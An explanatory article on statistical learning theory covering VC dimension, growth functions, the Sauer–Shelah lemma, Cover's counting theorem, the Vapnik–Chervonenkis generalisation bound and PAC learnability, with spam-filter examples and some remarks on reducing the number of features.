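# VC dimension, model capacity and generalisation guarantees, and when reducing the number of dimensions helps

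## Training error, true error and the class of models a learner can choose from

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when a rule learned from examples will also work on new examples. It began in Russia in the 1960s, according to *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008), and became widely popular in the 1990s along with the support vector machine, a method for separating two classes of data. Its central results are guarantees that limit how much worse a learned rule can do on new data than on the data it was learned from. These limits depend on the number of examples and on the capacity of the model, which is roughly the variety of patterns the model could fit. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced the best-known measure of capacity, the VC dimension. Cutting the number of features in the data improves the guarantee only under some conditions,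 although many people expect it to help because the capacity of simple models grows with the number of features.

### The setting

A spam filter can be learned from n emails, each marked as spam or not spam. Each email is represented by d numbers, called features, such as how often each of d words occurs in it. A learning algorithm, or learner, takes these training examples and returns a rule that labels any email as spam or not spam.

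The theory assumes that all examples, past and future, are drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution over emails and their labels. This distribution can have any shape, and the learner does not know it. Labels can be partly random, since people who sort spam by hand make mistakes. Independence is the more demanding assumption. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give drug discovery as an example where it fails. Testing a chemical compound is expensive, so chemists test only a few carefully chosen ones. The tested compounds are therefore not a random sample of compounds in general, and the guarantees below do not apply to them. The guarantees also do not apply if spammers change their wording after the training emails are collected.

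The **true error** of a rule is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example from the distribution. The **training error** is the fraction of the n training examples that it mislabels. The learner can compute only the training error. The **generalisation gap** is the true error minus the training error. A rule can have a small gap and still be poor. For example, a filter that mislabels 40% of both the training emails and new emails has a gap of zero.

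The learner picks its rule from a **hypothesis class**, a set of rules that someone fixes before seeing the data. The main example here is the class of **linear classifiers**, or halfspaces. A linear classifier gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and an offset b, and looks at the sign:

predict +1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b > 0, and −1 otherwise.

The points where the sum is zero form a hyperplane (a line when d = 2, a plane when d = 3), and the rule labels each point by the side it lies on. Choosing a linear classifier therefore means choosing d + 1 numbers.

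The obvious way to choose is to take any rule in the class with the lowest training error. This is **empirical risk minimisation** (ERM), one of the two principles of learning that Vapnik (1991) considers in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*.

### A fixed rule and a chosen rule

Suppose someone writes down a spam rule before looking at any of the emails. Each training example then works like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with probability equal to the rule's true error, and the training error is the fraction of tosses that land that way. How far can such a fraction stray from the underlying probability? Wassily Hoeffding answered this in 1963, in *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables* (reprinted 1994). For errors, which are either 0 or 1 on each example, Hoeffding's inequality reads

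P(|training error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two errors differ by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). With 10,000 emails and δ = 0.05, this is 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points. The bound does not depend on d or on the complexity of the rule, so it is the same for a fixed rule with two weights as for a fixed rule with a billion.

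This is also why a held-out test set works. According to *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), the inequality applies when the examples used to measure the error are independent of the examples used to produce the rule. So 10,000 fresh labelled emails are enough to estimate a finished filter's error to within 1.4 percentage points, whatever class the filter came from. Capacity bounds, by contrast, give a limit before training on the gap between training error and true error for every rule the learner might return, and they show what makes that gap large.

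Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the training error of a rule that the learner picked after seeing the data is a mistake, and the result can be badly wrong. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give an example in which inputs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is −1 below one half and +1 from one half up. The learner returns a rule that repeats the stored label on every training point and answers +1 everywhere else. Its training error is 0, so ERM can choose it, but its true error is 1/2, the same as guessing. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, point out that a polynomial of high enough degree, thresholded at zero, can represent a memorising rule of this kind. ERM over all polynomials can therefore return such a rule even if nobody intended it.

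Sutherland (2025) notes in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes* that the chosen rule depends on the whole training set, so its mistakes on the first and second examples are no longer independent. Selection alone can make the training error misleading, even without memorising. Suppose 1,000 rules each guess at random on 10 emails. Any one rule has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one does is about 62%. If one does, ERM will pick it and report a training error of zero, although its true error is 1/2.

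### The bound for a finite class

The standard solution is to require the gap between training error and true error to be small for every rule in the class at the same time, a property called **uniform convergence**. The gap is then small for whichever rule the learner picks, whether by ERM or any other method.

For a class of M rules the derivation takes two steps. Fix one rule. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of drawing a training set on which this rule's two errors differ by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Now use the union bound, the elementary fact that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. There are M rules, so

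P(some rule in the class has errors that differ by ε or more) ≤ 2M·exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving again gives the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class satisfies

|true error − training error| ≤ √((ln M + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)),

which is of order √(ln(M/δ)/n). The only change from the fixed rule is the term ln M. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes it as the price of searching the class, and the price is low because it is a logarithm. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05:

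| Rules in the class, M | ln M | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.023 |
| 10^100 | 230 | 0.108 |
| 10^10,000 | 23,026 | 1.07 |

Going from one rule to a thousand raises the limit on the gap between training error and true error by less than one percentage point. Even with 10^100 rules, a filter with 3% training error has a true error of at most 13.8%. The limit of 1.07 in the last row is vacuous, because the gap between two errors can never exceed 1. Halving the limit takes four times as many examples. Much higher confidence requires only a slightly looser limit. For M = 1,000, lowering δ from one in twenty to one in a million raises it from 0.023 to 0.033.

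These figures are upper limits that hold with probability 1 − δ over the draw of the training set. In at most a fraction δ of draws, here one in twenty, the training set is so unrepresentative that the gap for some rule in the class exceeds the limit. In the other draws, the actual gap may be anything below the limit, and is often far below it. One reason is that Hoeffding's inequality allows the same gap for every rule, regardless of how much the rule's loss varies. *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (2009) addresses this by taking the variance of each rule's loss into account. Over 10,000 examples, the training error of a fixed rule with a true error of 1% typically differs from the true error by about 0.1 percentage points, but Hoeffding's inequality allows a gap of 1.4 points.

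When some rule in the class is perfect, a tighter bound holds. ERM then always returns a rule with zero training error, so it can go wrong only if a bad rule happens to make no mistakes on the sample. For a rule with true error above ε, the probability of making no mistakes on n independent examples is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than exp(−εn). Zhao adds this up over M rules to show that the true error is at most (ln M + ln(1/δ))/n. For M = 10^100 and the same 10,000 emails, that is 2.3%, compared with 10.8 percentage points from the general bound.

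The union bound also overestimates the risk. In the guessing example, it puts the chance of a perfect-looking rule at no more than 1,000/1,024, or 98%, when the correct figure is 62%. If the thousand rules were copies of one another, the correct figure would be 0.1%, but the union bound would still give 98%. Real classes are more like the copies. Changing one weight of a classifier by 0.00001 produces a "new" rule that errs on almost exactly the same emails, yet the union bound adds that rule's full probability to the total. Sutherland applies the bound to an image-recognition network that takes up 100 megabytes, or 800 million bits, so M is at most 2 to the power 800 million and ln M is about 554 million. Training would need about 28 billion examples for the bound to guarantee, with a probability of only 50%, that the network ERM picks is within 20 percentage points of the best one in the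 class.

### Infinite classes

Linear classifiers have real-valued weights, so even in two dimensions there are infinitely many lines to choose from. This makes both M and the bound infinite, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for the class one would most like to understand.

One workaround, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the discretization trick, uses the fact that a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, say 64. A linear classifier in d dimensions is then one of at most 2^(64(d+1)) possibilities, so ln M is at most about 44.4(d + 1). With 10,000 emails and δ = 0.05, the limit on the gap is 0.16 for 10 features, 0.47 for 100 and more than 1 for 1,000. The guarantee therefore depends on the number of features, with the limit scaling roughly as √(d/n), but the constant in front depends on the number of bits per weight. Storing the weights in 32 bits lowers the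 limit for 100 features from 0.47 to 0.33, though it changes hardly anything about the emails or the available hyperplanes.

A simpler class shows that counting rules is the wrong way to measure size, because it has infinitely many rules and is still very easy to learn. Let each example be a single number, and let the class consist of all cutoffs, where a cutoff labels everything below it +1 and everything else −1. Assume one cutoff is perfect, and mark off a strip on each side of it that holds a probability of ε. If at least one training example falls in each strip, ERM has to place its cutoff between those two examples, and its true error is at most ε. All n examples miss a given strip with probability at most exp(−εn), so the chance of failure is at most 2·exp(−εn). Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David conclude that ln(2/δ)/ε examples are enough, which is 369 examples for an error of at most 1%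 with 95% confidence. A useful measure of size has to reflect how few distinct labellings of a sample the cutoffs can produce, and the VC dimension is based on that count.

### What a rich class costs and what a poor one costs

If a small class has a small gap, why not always use a tiny one? The trouble is that it may contain no good rule. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David split the true error of the rule that ERM returns into two parts:

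true error = approximation error + estimation error.

The **approximation error** is the true error of the best rule in the class. More data does not reduce it. It includes any unavoidable error that arises because the labels are partly random. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf subtract that part, but the simpler definition is enough here. The **estimation error** is the true error of the chosen rule minus that of the best rule in the class, and it arises because the learner had to choose using training error.

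When uniform convergence keeps every rule's training error within ε of its true error, the estimation error is at most 2ε. The chosen rule's true error is at most its training error plus ε. Its training error is no higher than the best rule's, because ERM minimises training error, and the best rule's training error is at most its own true error plus ε.

Suppose the best of 1,000 simple filters has a true error of 10%, and the best of 10^100 elaborate ones has 2%. With 10,000 emails, ERM's guaranteed upper limit on true error is 14.6% for the simple class and 23.6% for the elaborate one. With a million emails, the limits are 10.5% and 4.2%, so the elaborate class now has the better guarantee. In practice, nobody knows the 10% and the 2% in advance. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, stresses that the guarantee for ERM holds for any distribution, but only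 relative to the class. It assures that ERM will come close to the best rule in the class, but judging whether that rule is any good takes prior knowledge of the problem.

A learner cannot avoid choosing a class of models by allowing every possible rule. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove this with a "no free lunch" theorem. For any learning algorithm and any training set size smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution on which some rule makes no errors, but the algorithm has at least a 1/7 probability of returning a rule with an error of at least 1/8.

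Their textbook also has an exercise that applies the trade-off to the choice of features. A designer wants to predict heart attacks using either two measurements (blood pressure and body-mass index) or five (the same two plus age, physical activity and income). In both cases the rule is a box, defined by a range for each measurement. Every box in two measurements is also a box in five with the other three ranges unlimited, so the larger set of features cannot raise the approximation error. But it also gives ERM more ways to fit chance patterns in the sample. The two measurements may well be the safer choice when there are few patients, and the five when there are many.

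Dimensionality reduction makes a similar trade without necessarily discarding any particular measurement. It maps each example's d features to a shorter list of k numbers, commonly by multiplying them by a matrix, and the learner works with that list. One might expect this to help if the shorter list still allows a good rule, because a linear classifier on k numbers has only k + 1 parameters, which should mean a smaller class of models and a smaller gap between training error and true error.

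## How VC dimension measures the richness of a class

Infinitely many cutoffs can label five different numbers on a line, but moving a cutoff changes the labels only when it passes one of the numbers. The class therefore produces only six labellings, from all −1 to all +1. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, measured the size of a class by this kind of count instead of by its number of rules.

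The **growth function** of a class, written m(n) here, is the largest number of different ways its rules can label n points, over all choices of the points. It never exceeds 2ⁿ, because each point has two possible labels. For cutoffs it is n + 1. It reaches 2ⁿ for every n when the class consists of all open subsets of the segment from 0 to 1 and each rule answers +1 inside its set. This is because tiny intervals around the points that should get +1 together form an open set.

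For linear classifiers, Vapnik and Chervonenkis counted labellings by swapping the roles of data and weights. They considered rules that answer +1 when w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d is at least 1. Each data point then defines a hyperplane in the space of possible weights, with the weights that label the point +1 on one side and the weights that label it −1 on the other. Together, n data points cut the space of weights into cells, and all the weights in one cell give the n points the same labels. The number of labellings is the number of cells. With two weights, three lines cut the plane into at most seven cells, so these rules cannot produce all eight labellings of any three points. (They always give the origin −1, which makes them a smaller class than all linear classifiers in the plane.)

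### Shattering and VC dimension

A class **shatters** a set of n points if its rules produce all 2ⁿ labellings of that set. The **VC dimension** of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters sets of every size. Equivalently, it is the largest n for which m(n) = 2ⁿ.

Shattering a set requires a class to produce every labelling of it, an idea Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David take from the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose a class shatters a set of 2n points and a learner sees the labels of n of them. Those labels give no information about the other n, because however the rest are labelled, some rule in the class fits all 2n points. As in the theorem, there is then a distribution on which the learner is liable to do badly even though some rule in the class is perfect. If the VC dimension is infinite, such a distribution exists for every size of training set.

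Proving that a class has VC dimension v takes two arguments. The lower bound requires finding just one set of v points that the class shatters. The upper bound requires showing that the class shatters no set of v + 1 points, so the argument must cover every possible placement of those points.

- **Cutoffs** have VC dimension 1. A cutoff can give a single point either label. Of two points, it cannot give −1 to the smaller and +1 to the larger, since it answers +1 below the cutoff.
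- **Intervals**, which answer +1 inside and −1 outside, have VC dimension 2. They produce all four labellings of two points, but no interval contains the outer two of three points and leaves out the middle one. The points inside an interval are always a run of neighbours, so m(n) = n(n + 1)/2 + 1.
- **Boxes** in d dimensions have VC dimension 2d. In the plane, take any five points and pick out a leftmost, a rightmost, a lowest and a highest one. A box that contains these also contains any point left over. The heart-attack rules of the previous section therefore have VC dimension 4 with two measurements and 10 with five.

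Linear classifiers in the plane have a VC dimension of 3. If three points do not lie on one line, a line can separate any one of them from the other two or leave all three on the same side. Swapping the labels of the two sides gives the remaining labellings, for eight in all. Three points on a common line cannot be labelled in all eight ways, because no line separates the middle point from the outer two, but the definition requires only one placement that works.

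Lines cannot shatter four points, however the points are placed. The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* splits the proof into two cases. If the points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from all of them. In each case, lines can produce all but two of the sixteen labellings, the one just described and the same one with all signs flipped. Zhao warns that finding a line that separates one particular labelling of four points proves nothing about shattering.

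VC dimension also avoids the overcounting in the union bound. A class of M rules produces at most M labellings, so its VC dimension is at most log₂ M and can be much smaller. A thousand copies of one rule have VC dimension 0, and a million different cutoffs have VC dimension 1, although log₂ of a million is about 20.

### Linear classifiers in d dimensions

Linear classifiers with an offset have VC dimension d + 1 on d features. To show that it is at least d + 1, the lecture notes *VC Dimension & The Fundamental Theorem* use the origin and the d unit vectors, where the i-th unit vector has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the origin should get label y₀ and the i-th unit vector label yᵢ, each +1 or −1. The classifier with weights wᵢ = yᵢ and offset b = y₀/2 produces these labels. At the origin, the weighted sum plus the offset is y₀/2, which has the sign of y₀. At the i-th unit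 vector it is yᵢ + y₀/2, which has the sign of yᵢ because y₀/2 is smaller in magnitude than yᵢ. This works for all 2^(d+1) choices of labels, so the class shatters these d + 1 points.

The upper half uses Radon's theorem, by which any d + 2 points in d dimensions split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. The convex hull of a group is the set of all weighted averages of its points, so for three points in the plane it is the filled-in triangle. To prove the theorem, look for numbers a₁, …, a_(d+2), not all zero, that satisfy

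a₁x₁ + … + a_(d+2)x_(d+2) = 0 and a₁ + … + a_(d+2) = 0.

The condition on the points gives one equation for each of the d coordinates, and the condition on the sum adds one more. That makes d + 1 linear equations in d + 2 unknowns, all with zero on the right, so a solution other than all zeros exists. Its numbers sum to zero but are not all zero, so some are positive and some are negative. The points with positive numbers form group P, and the rest form group Q. Moving the negative terms in the condition on the points to the other side and dividing by the sum of the positive numbers gives a single point that is a weighted average of points in P and also of points in Q.

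Suppose a linear classifier gave +1 to all of P and −1 to all of Q. An average of points on one side of a hyperplane stays on that side, so the shared point would have to lie on both sides, which is impossible. Every set of d + 2 points therefore has a labelling that no linear classifier can produce. *Extended VC-dimension, and Radon and Tverberg type theorems* (2025) draws the same conclusion from Radon's theorem. For the corners of a unit square, the numbers are +1 for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and −1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1). The shared point is the centre of the square, and the impossible labelling gives one label to each diagonal pair of corners and the opposite label to the other pair.

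Without an offset, the hyperplane must pass through the origin and the VC dimension is d, as *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out. The offset adds exactly one to the VC dimension because it acts like the weight on an extra feature that always equals 1. A linear spam filter that uses 1,000 word frequencies and an offset therefore has VC dimension 1,001.

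### From 2ⁿ to a polynomial

Up to the VC dimension v, the growth function equals 2ⁿ. For larger n the definition alone guarantees only that at least one labelling is missing, which would leave up to 2ⁿ − 1. The **Sauer–Shelah lemma** gives a far lower limit:

m(n) ≤ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, v),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of n points. For n ≥ v the right-hand side is at most (en/v)^v, a polynomial in n of degree v. The table uses v = 3, the VC dimension of linear classifiers in the plane.

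| Points, n | All labellings, 2ⁿ | Limit for VC dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 176 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,351 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 166,751 |

Doubling a large n multiplies the limit by about 8 but squares the number of all labellings. Every class either has a finite VC dimension and polynomial growth, or produces all 2ⁿ labellings for every n.

Several people found the lemma independently. *On the Column Number of Delta-Modular Matrices* (2026) credits Vapnik and Chervonenkis with an earlier and slightly weaker form. In their 1971 paper, the growth function is either always 2ⁿ or never above n^(v+1) + 1, so the exponent is one higher than necessary. Norbert Sauer proved the sharper version in response to a problem posed by Paul Erdős, and Saharon Shelah, with Micha Perles, proved it for use in mathematical logic. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David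 repeat a story that Perles later forgot the result and proved it again.

Their textbook derives the lemma from the stronger claim that, on any set of n points, a class produces at most as many labellings as there are subsets it shatters, counting the empty set. The lemma follows because no shattered subset has more than v points, and the sum above counts all subsets with at most v points.

The claim follows by induction on n. If we remove one point, c, each labelling of the remaining points extends to c with either one label or both. The number of labellings of all n points is therefore the number of distinct labellings of the remaining points, plus the number of those that extend both ways. By the induction hypothesis, the first number is at most the number of shattered subsets without c. The hypothesis also implies that the labellings that extend both ways shatter at least as many subsets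 as there are such labellings. Adding c to any of these subsets gives another subset that the class shatters, because both labels are available on c. These subsets all contain c and the earlier ones don't, so no subset is counted twice, and the total number of labellings is at most the number of shattered subsets.

For example, cutoffs on three points produce four labellings: −−−, +−−, ++− and +++. Removing the leftmost point leaves three distinct labellings, −−, +− and ++. Only −− occurs with both labels of the removed point, so it counts twice, and the total is 3 + 1 = 4. The class also shatters exactly four subsets of the three points, the empty set and the three single points.

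In generalisation guarantees, the logarithm of the growth function replaces the ln M used for a finite class. Linear classifiers on 100 features have VC dimension 101, so on 10,000 emails the logarithm of the number of possible labellings is at most 101 × ln(10,000e/101), or about 565. It would be 6,931 if every labelling were possible. The discretization trick gives about 4,480 with 64-bit numbers, whereas the number of labellings does not depend on the number format.

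### VC dimension and the number of parameters

For some classes, the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters. Linear classifiers are one example, where both are d + 1. An exercise in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David gives a more general condition. If each rule takes the sign of a function, and the functions form a vector space, meaning that sums and multiples of functions in the family are also in the family, then the VC dimension equals the dimension of that space. For example, thresholded polynomials of degree at most 2 in 100 features have 5,151 coefficients, and their VC dimension is the same. For thresholded polynomials of degree at most r in one variable, the VC dimension is r + 1. It is therefore infinite for polynomials of all degrees together, the class in which ERM could return a rule that memorises its training set.

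For other shapes, the VC dimension can differ from the number of parameters. Six coordinates specify a triangle in the plane, but the class of triangles has VC dimension 7. *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* gives a VC dimension of 2r + 1 for convex polygons with r corners. Without a limit on the number of corners, the VC dimension is infinite because, for any labelling of any number of points on a circle, the polygon whose corners are the points labelled +1 excludes all the others.

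A far more extreme case is the class of rules sign(sin(tx)), which has a single parameter t but infinite VC dimension. Each rule classifies a number x by the sign of a sine wave, and t sets how fast the wave oscillates. A short proof, based on a hint in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, uses binary expansions. To shatter n points, we list all 2ⁿ labellings in some order and give each point a binary expansion whose m-th digit is 0 if labelling m assigns it +1 and 1 if labelling m assigns it −1. We end every expansion with an extra 1 so that the sine is never zero. Setting t = 2^m·π then produces labelling m, because the m-th binary digit of x determines whether sin(2^m·πx) is positive or negative.

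For two points, taking the labellings in the order ++, +−, −+, −− gives the binary expansions 0.00111 and 0.01011, or 7/32 and 11/32. The values t = 2π, 4π, 8π and 16π then produce the four labellings in that order.

The trick depends on t having unlimited precision. With ten points there are 1,024 labellings, and the last one needs t = 2^1024·π, which is too large for the standard 64-bit number format. If t has only 64 bits, the class contains at most 2⁶⁴ rules and its VC dimension is at most 64. A real-valued parameter can hold any amount of information, so the number of parameters doesn't measure how much information a rule can use.

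Chornomaz, Moran and Waknine (2024), in *On Reductions and Representations of Learning Problems in Euclidean Spaces*, found a condition under which VC dimension does set a minimum number of parameters. They studied learners that turn classification into **stochastic convex optimisation**, the problem of finding a point in a convex set that minimises the average of many convex loss functions. A support vector machine does this by turning each example x with label y into a loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)), and then turning the best weights w and offset b back into a classifier. Computer scientists call such a translation between problems a reduction, which is unrelated to dropping features.

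The theorem applies when some rule in the class labels the data perfectly and losses are always finite. If every nearly optimal solution of the convex problem translates back into a classifier whose error is below some fixed level under 1/2, then the convex problem must have at least as many dimensions as the VC dimension of the class. The support vector machine meets this limit exactly for linear classifiers with an offset, since on d-dimensional data it uses d + 1 numbers, which is also the VC dimension of that class.

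Sometimes the convex problem needs exponentially more dimensions than the VC dimension. Let the inputs be all strings of 1,024 signs, and let rule number i return the i-th sign. There are only 1,024 rules, so the VC dimension is at most log₂ 1,024 = 10. The theorem's second lower limit on the number of dimensions is the **dual VC dimension** minus one. The dual VC dimension is the largest number of rules whose answers occur in every possible combination as the input varies. Here it is 1,024, because every combination of signs is itself an input, so the convex problem needs at least 1,023 dimensions.

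Convexity is essential to this result. Chornomaz and colleagues show that with continuous but non-convex losses, one dimension is enough for any finite class, since each rule can have its own point on a line. For convex problems, VC dimension gives a lower bound on the number of dimensions needed. They leave open whether some function of it also gives an upper bound, so a small VC dimension is not known to guarantee that a small convex model exists.

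### Cover's count of separable labellings

Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 gives the exact number of labellings that linear classifiers can produce. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives it for hyperplanes through the origin. With an offset, which adds one dimension, the number for n points with d features is

2 × [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d)].

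The points must be in general position, which in the plane means that no three lie on a line. The derivation adds points one at a time. If a hyperplane that produces a given labelling of the old points can pass through the new point, shifting it slightly to one side or the other gives the new point either label, so that labelling becomes two. Otherwise the new point can take only one label. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through the new point removes one degree of freedom, so the number of labellings that become two equals the number of labellings hyperplanes can produce on the old points in one dimension fewer.

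In the plane, the formula gives 14 labellings of 4 points, 92 of 10 and 9,902 of 100. The Sauer–Shelah limits are 15, 176 and 166,751. These limits are higher because the lemma covers every class of VC dimension 3, including classes that produce more labellings than lines do.

VC dimension is the largest n at which all labellings are possible, and Cover's formula gives the share of labellings that a linear classifier can produce at larger n. With 100 features and an offset, that share falls as follows.

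| Points in general position | Share of labellings that are separable |
|---|---|
| 101 (the VC dimension) | 100% |
| 150 | more than 99.999% |
| 202 | 50% |
| 250 | about 0.1% |

The share is exactly one half when the number of points is twice the VC dimension, for any number of features. If someone labelled 150 emails by tossing a coin, a linear filter with 100 features could almost certainly still reach zero training error, even though no class of VC dimension 101 shatters 150 points. Real emails may allow fewer labellings than the formula gives, because they need not be in general position. If all 150 emails lay in one flat plane, linear classifiers could produce at most 22,352 of the roughly 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ possible labellings, the same limit as for lines separating 150 points in two dimensions.

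## The guarantee Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved, and how to choose a class with it

The bound for a finite class adds up one failure probability for each rule. Linear classifiers produce only a limited number of labellings of n emails, but adding up one failure probability for each labelling doesn't directly give a bound. Two filters that label every training email alike have the same training error, but they may disagree on other emails, so their true errors can differ. A single labelling therefore covers infinitely many different gaps between training error and true error. In 1971, Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this problem by comparing the training error with the error on a second sample, so that only the finitely many emails in the two samples matter.

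### The ghost-sample proof

*The Proof of the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) Inequality* (Nowak, 2009) takes four steps to bound the probability that some rule in the class has a training error and a true error more than ε apart. The proof assumes that nε² is at least 2, because for smaller values the final bound exceeds 1 and holds trivially.

The proof uses n further imaginary examples from the same distribution, called the **ghost sample** because nobody ever collects them. If the training set is misleading, meaning that some rule's training error is more than ε away from its true error, we can choose such a rule without looking at the ghost sample. The rule's error on the ghost sample is then within ε/2 of its true error with probability at least 1/2. When that happens, its errors on the two samples differ by more than ε/2. The probability of a misleading training set is therefore at most twice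 the probability that some rule's errors on the two samples differ by more than ε/2.

We now pair each training example with a ghost example and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the two. All 2n examples are independent draws from one distribution, so swapping changes no probabilities, but it reverses the sign of that pair's contribution to the difference between the two errors. If the randomly signed difference exceeds ε/2, then the training part or the ghost part must exceed ε/4. Both parts are equally likely to do so, so we can bound the probability by twice that of the training part alone, which no longer involves the ghost sample.

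The third step treats the training examples as fixed, so that only the coin tosses are random. The tosses give each rule's mistakes random plus or minus signs, and the step bounds the probability that the average of these signed mistakes exceeds ε/4 for some rule. Rules that label the n points alike make the same mistakes, so they have the same average. There are then at most m(n) different averages, where m(n) is the growth function, and the union bound can be taken over labellings instead of rules.

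Finally, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability for each labelling to 2·exp(−nε²/32). Multiplying everything together gives

P(some rule has errors that differ by more than ε) ≤ 8·m(n)·exp(−nε²/32).

If the class could produce all 2ⁿ labellings for every n, the right-hand side would grow with n and the bound would be useless. With VC dimension v, the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits m(n) to (en/v)^v, which grows far more slowly than the exponential shrinks. Solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class satisfies

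|true error − training error| ≤ √(32·(v·ln(en/v) + ln(8/δ))/n).

Apart from a logarithmic factor, the limit is of order √(v/n). van Erven (2026), in *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 5*, divides the proof into the same two steps, first bounding the gap in terms of the growth function and then bounding the growth function in terms of the VC dimension.

The constants make the limit loose. For a linear filter with 100 features and δ = 0.05, it is 1.35 with 10,000 emails, 0.51 with 100,000 and 0.18 with a million. Much of this looseness comes from halving ε twice in the proof. Nowak also states a sharper result, that the largest gap in the class, averaged over training sets, is at most 2√((ln m(n) + ln 2)/n), or 0.18 with 100,000 emails.

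### A faster rate when the training error is zero

The same idea gives a much better bound for a rule that makes no training errors. If its true error is above ε, it will make at least εn/2 mistakes on the ghost sample with probability at least 1/2. For the rule to look perfect, every one of those mistakes must have ended up in the ghost half. When coins decide the swaps, that happens with probability at most 2^(−εn/2). The union bound over the labellings of all 2n points, with the factor of 2 from the ghost sample, limits the chance of such a rule to 2·m(2n)·2^(−εn/2). Setting this equal to δ gives

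true error ≤ (2/n)·(v·log₂(2en/v) + log₂(2/δ)).

*The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) traces this bound to a theorem in Vapnik's 1982 book, and these constants to Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth in 1989. The bound is of order (v/n)·log(n/v), so halving it takes little more than twice as many examples, rather than four times as many. The argument needs only zero training error, so it applies even if no rule in the class is perfect on future emails. In that case, though, the learner becomes less likely to fit the whole sample as n grows.

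Suppose a linear filter on 10,000 word frequencies makes no mistakes on 100,000 training emails. Its class has VC dimension 10,001. With δ = 0.05, the bound is

(2/100,000)·(10,001 × 5.76 + 5.3) ≈ 1.15,

which is vacuous. A linear filter on 100 features, with VC dimension 101, has the bound

(2/100,000)·(101 × 12.39 + 5.3) ≈ 0.025.

If it also makes no training errors, its true error is at most 2.5%. The larger filter would need about 9.9 million emails for the same guarantee, because the bound depends almost entirely on the ratio of n to v. Vempala, in *Random Projection*, compares the number of examples needed with and without projection. Learning a halfspace in d dimensions takes on the order of (d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples, and projecting to k dimensions replaces d with k. The comparison assumes that the projection keeps the two classes separable.

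### Lower bounds, and what finite VC dimension guarantees

Hanneke collects results showing that no better proof or algorithm can remove the dependence on v when some rule in the class is perfect. For ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler, Kearns and Valiant showed in 1989 that every learner needs at least (v − 1)/(32ε) examples on some distribution. Blumer and colleagues showed that it also needs at least ((1 − ε)/ε)·ln(1/δ) examples.

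The larger spam filter shows why. Its class shatters some set of 10,001 points. Suppose 10,000 of these points have a probability of 1/100,000 each, the last has the remaining 90%, and coin tosses decide all the labels. Because the class shatters these points, one of its rules labels them all correctly however the coins fall. But each rare point has a 37% chance of being absent from a training set of 100,000 examples, and no learner can do better than guess the label of a point it hasn't seen. The average error is therefore at least 10% × 0.37 × 1/2, or about 1.8%.

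When no rule in the class is perfect, each shattered point's label can be random, like the flip of a slightly biased coin. The best rule predicts the likelier label at each point, so the learner must find out which way each coin is biased. Each point gets only about n/v examples, too few to detect a bias much smaller than √(v/n). Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) give the resulting lower bound in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*. A learner needs on the order of (v + log(1/δ))/ε² examples to get within ε of the lowest error in the class.

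These results fit a definition of learnability that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A class is **PAC learnable**, short for "probably approximately correct", if some algorithm can find a rule whose error is within ε of the best in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ. For every ε and δ, there must be a number of examples that is enough for this on every distribution. The **fundamental theorem of PAC learning** states that a class of two-label classifiers is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and that ERM is then one algorithm that works. The ghost-sample proof shows that a finite VC dimension is sufficient. It is also necessary, because when the VC dimension is infinite, the no-free-lunch argument gives, for every sample size, a distribution on which the algorithm fails.

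The words "on every distribution" matter because a class with infinite VC dimension can still be easy to learn on a particular distribution. If only ten different emails occur, no class can produce more than 1,024 labellings of them, and the training errors of all its rules converge to their true errors together. Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed that this convergence happens on a single distribution exactly when the expected logarithm of the number of labellings the class can produce on n random points grows more slowly than n.

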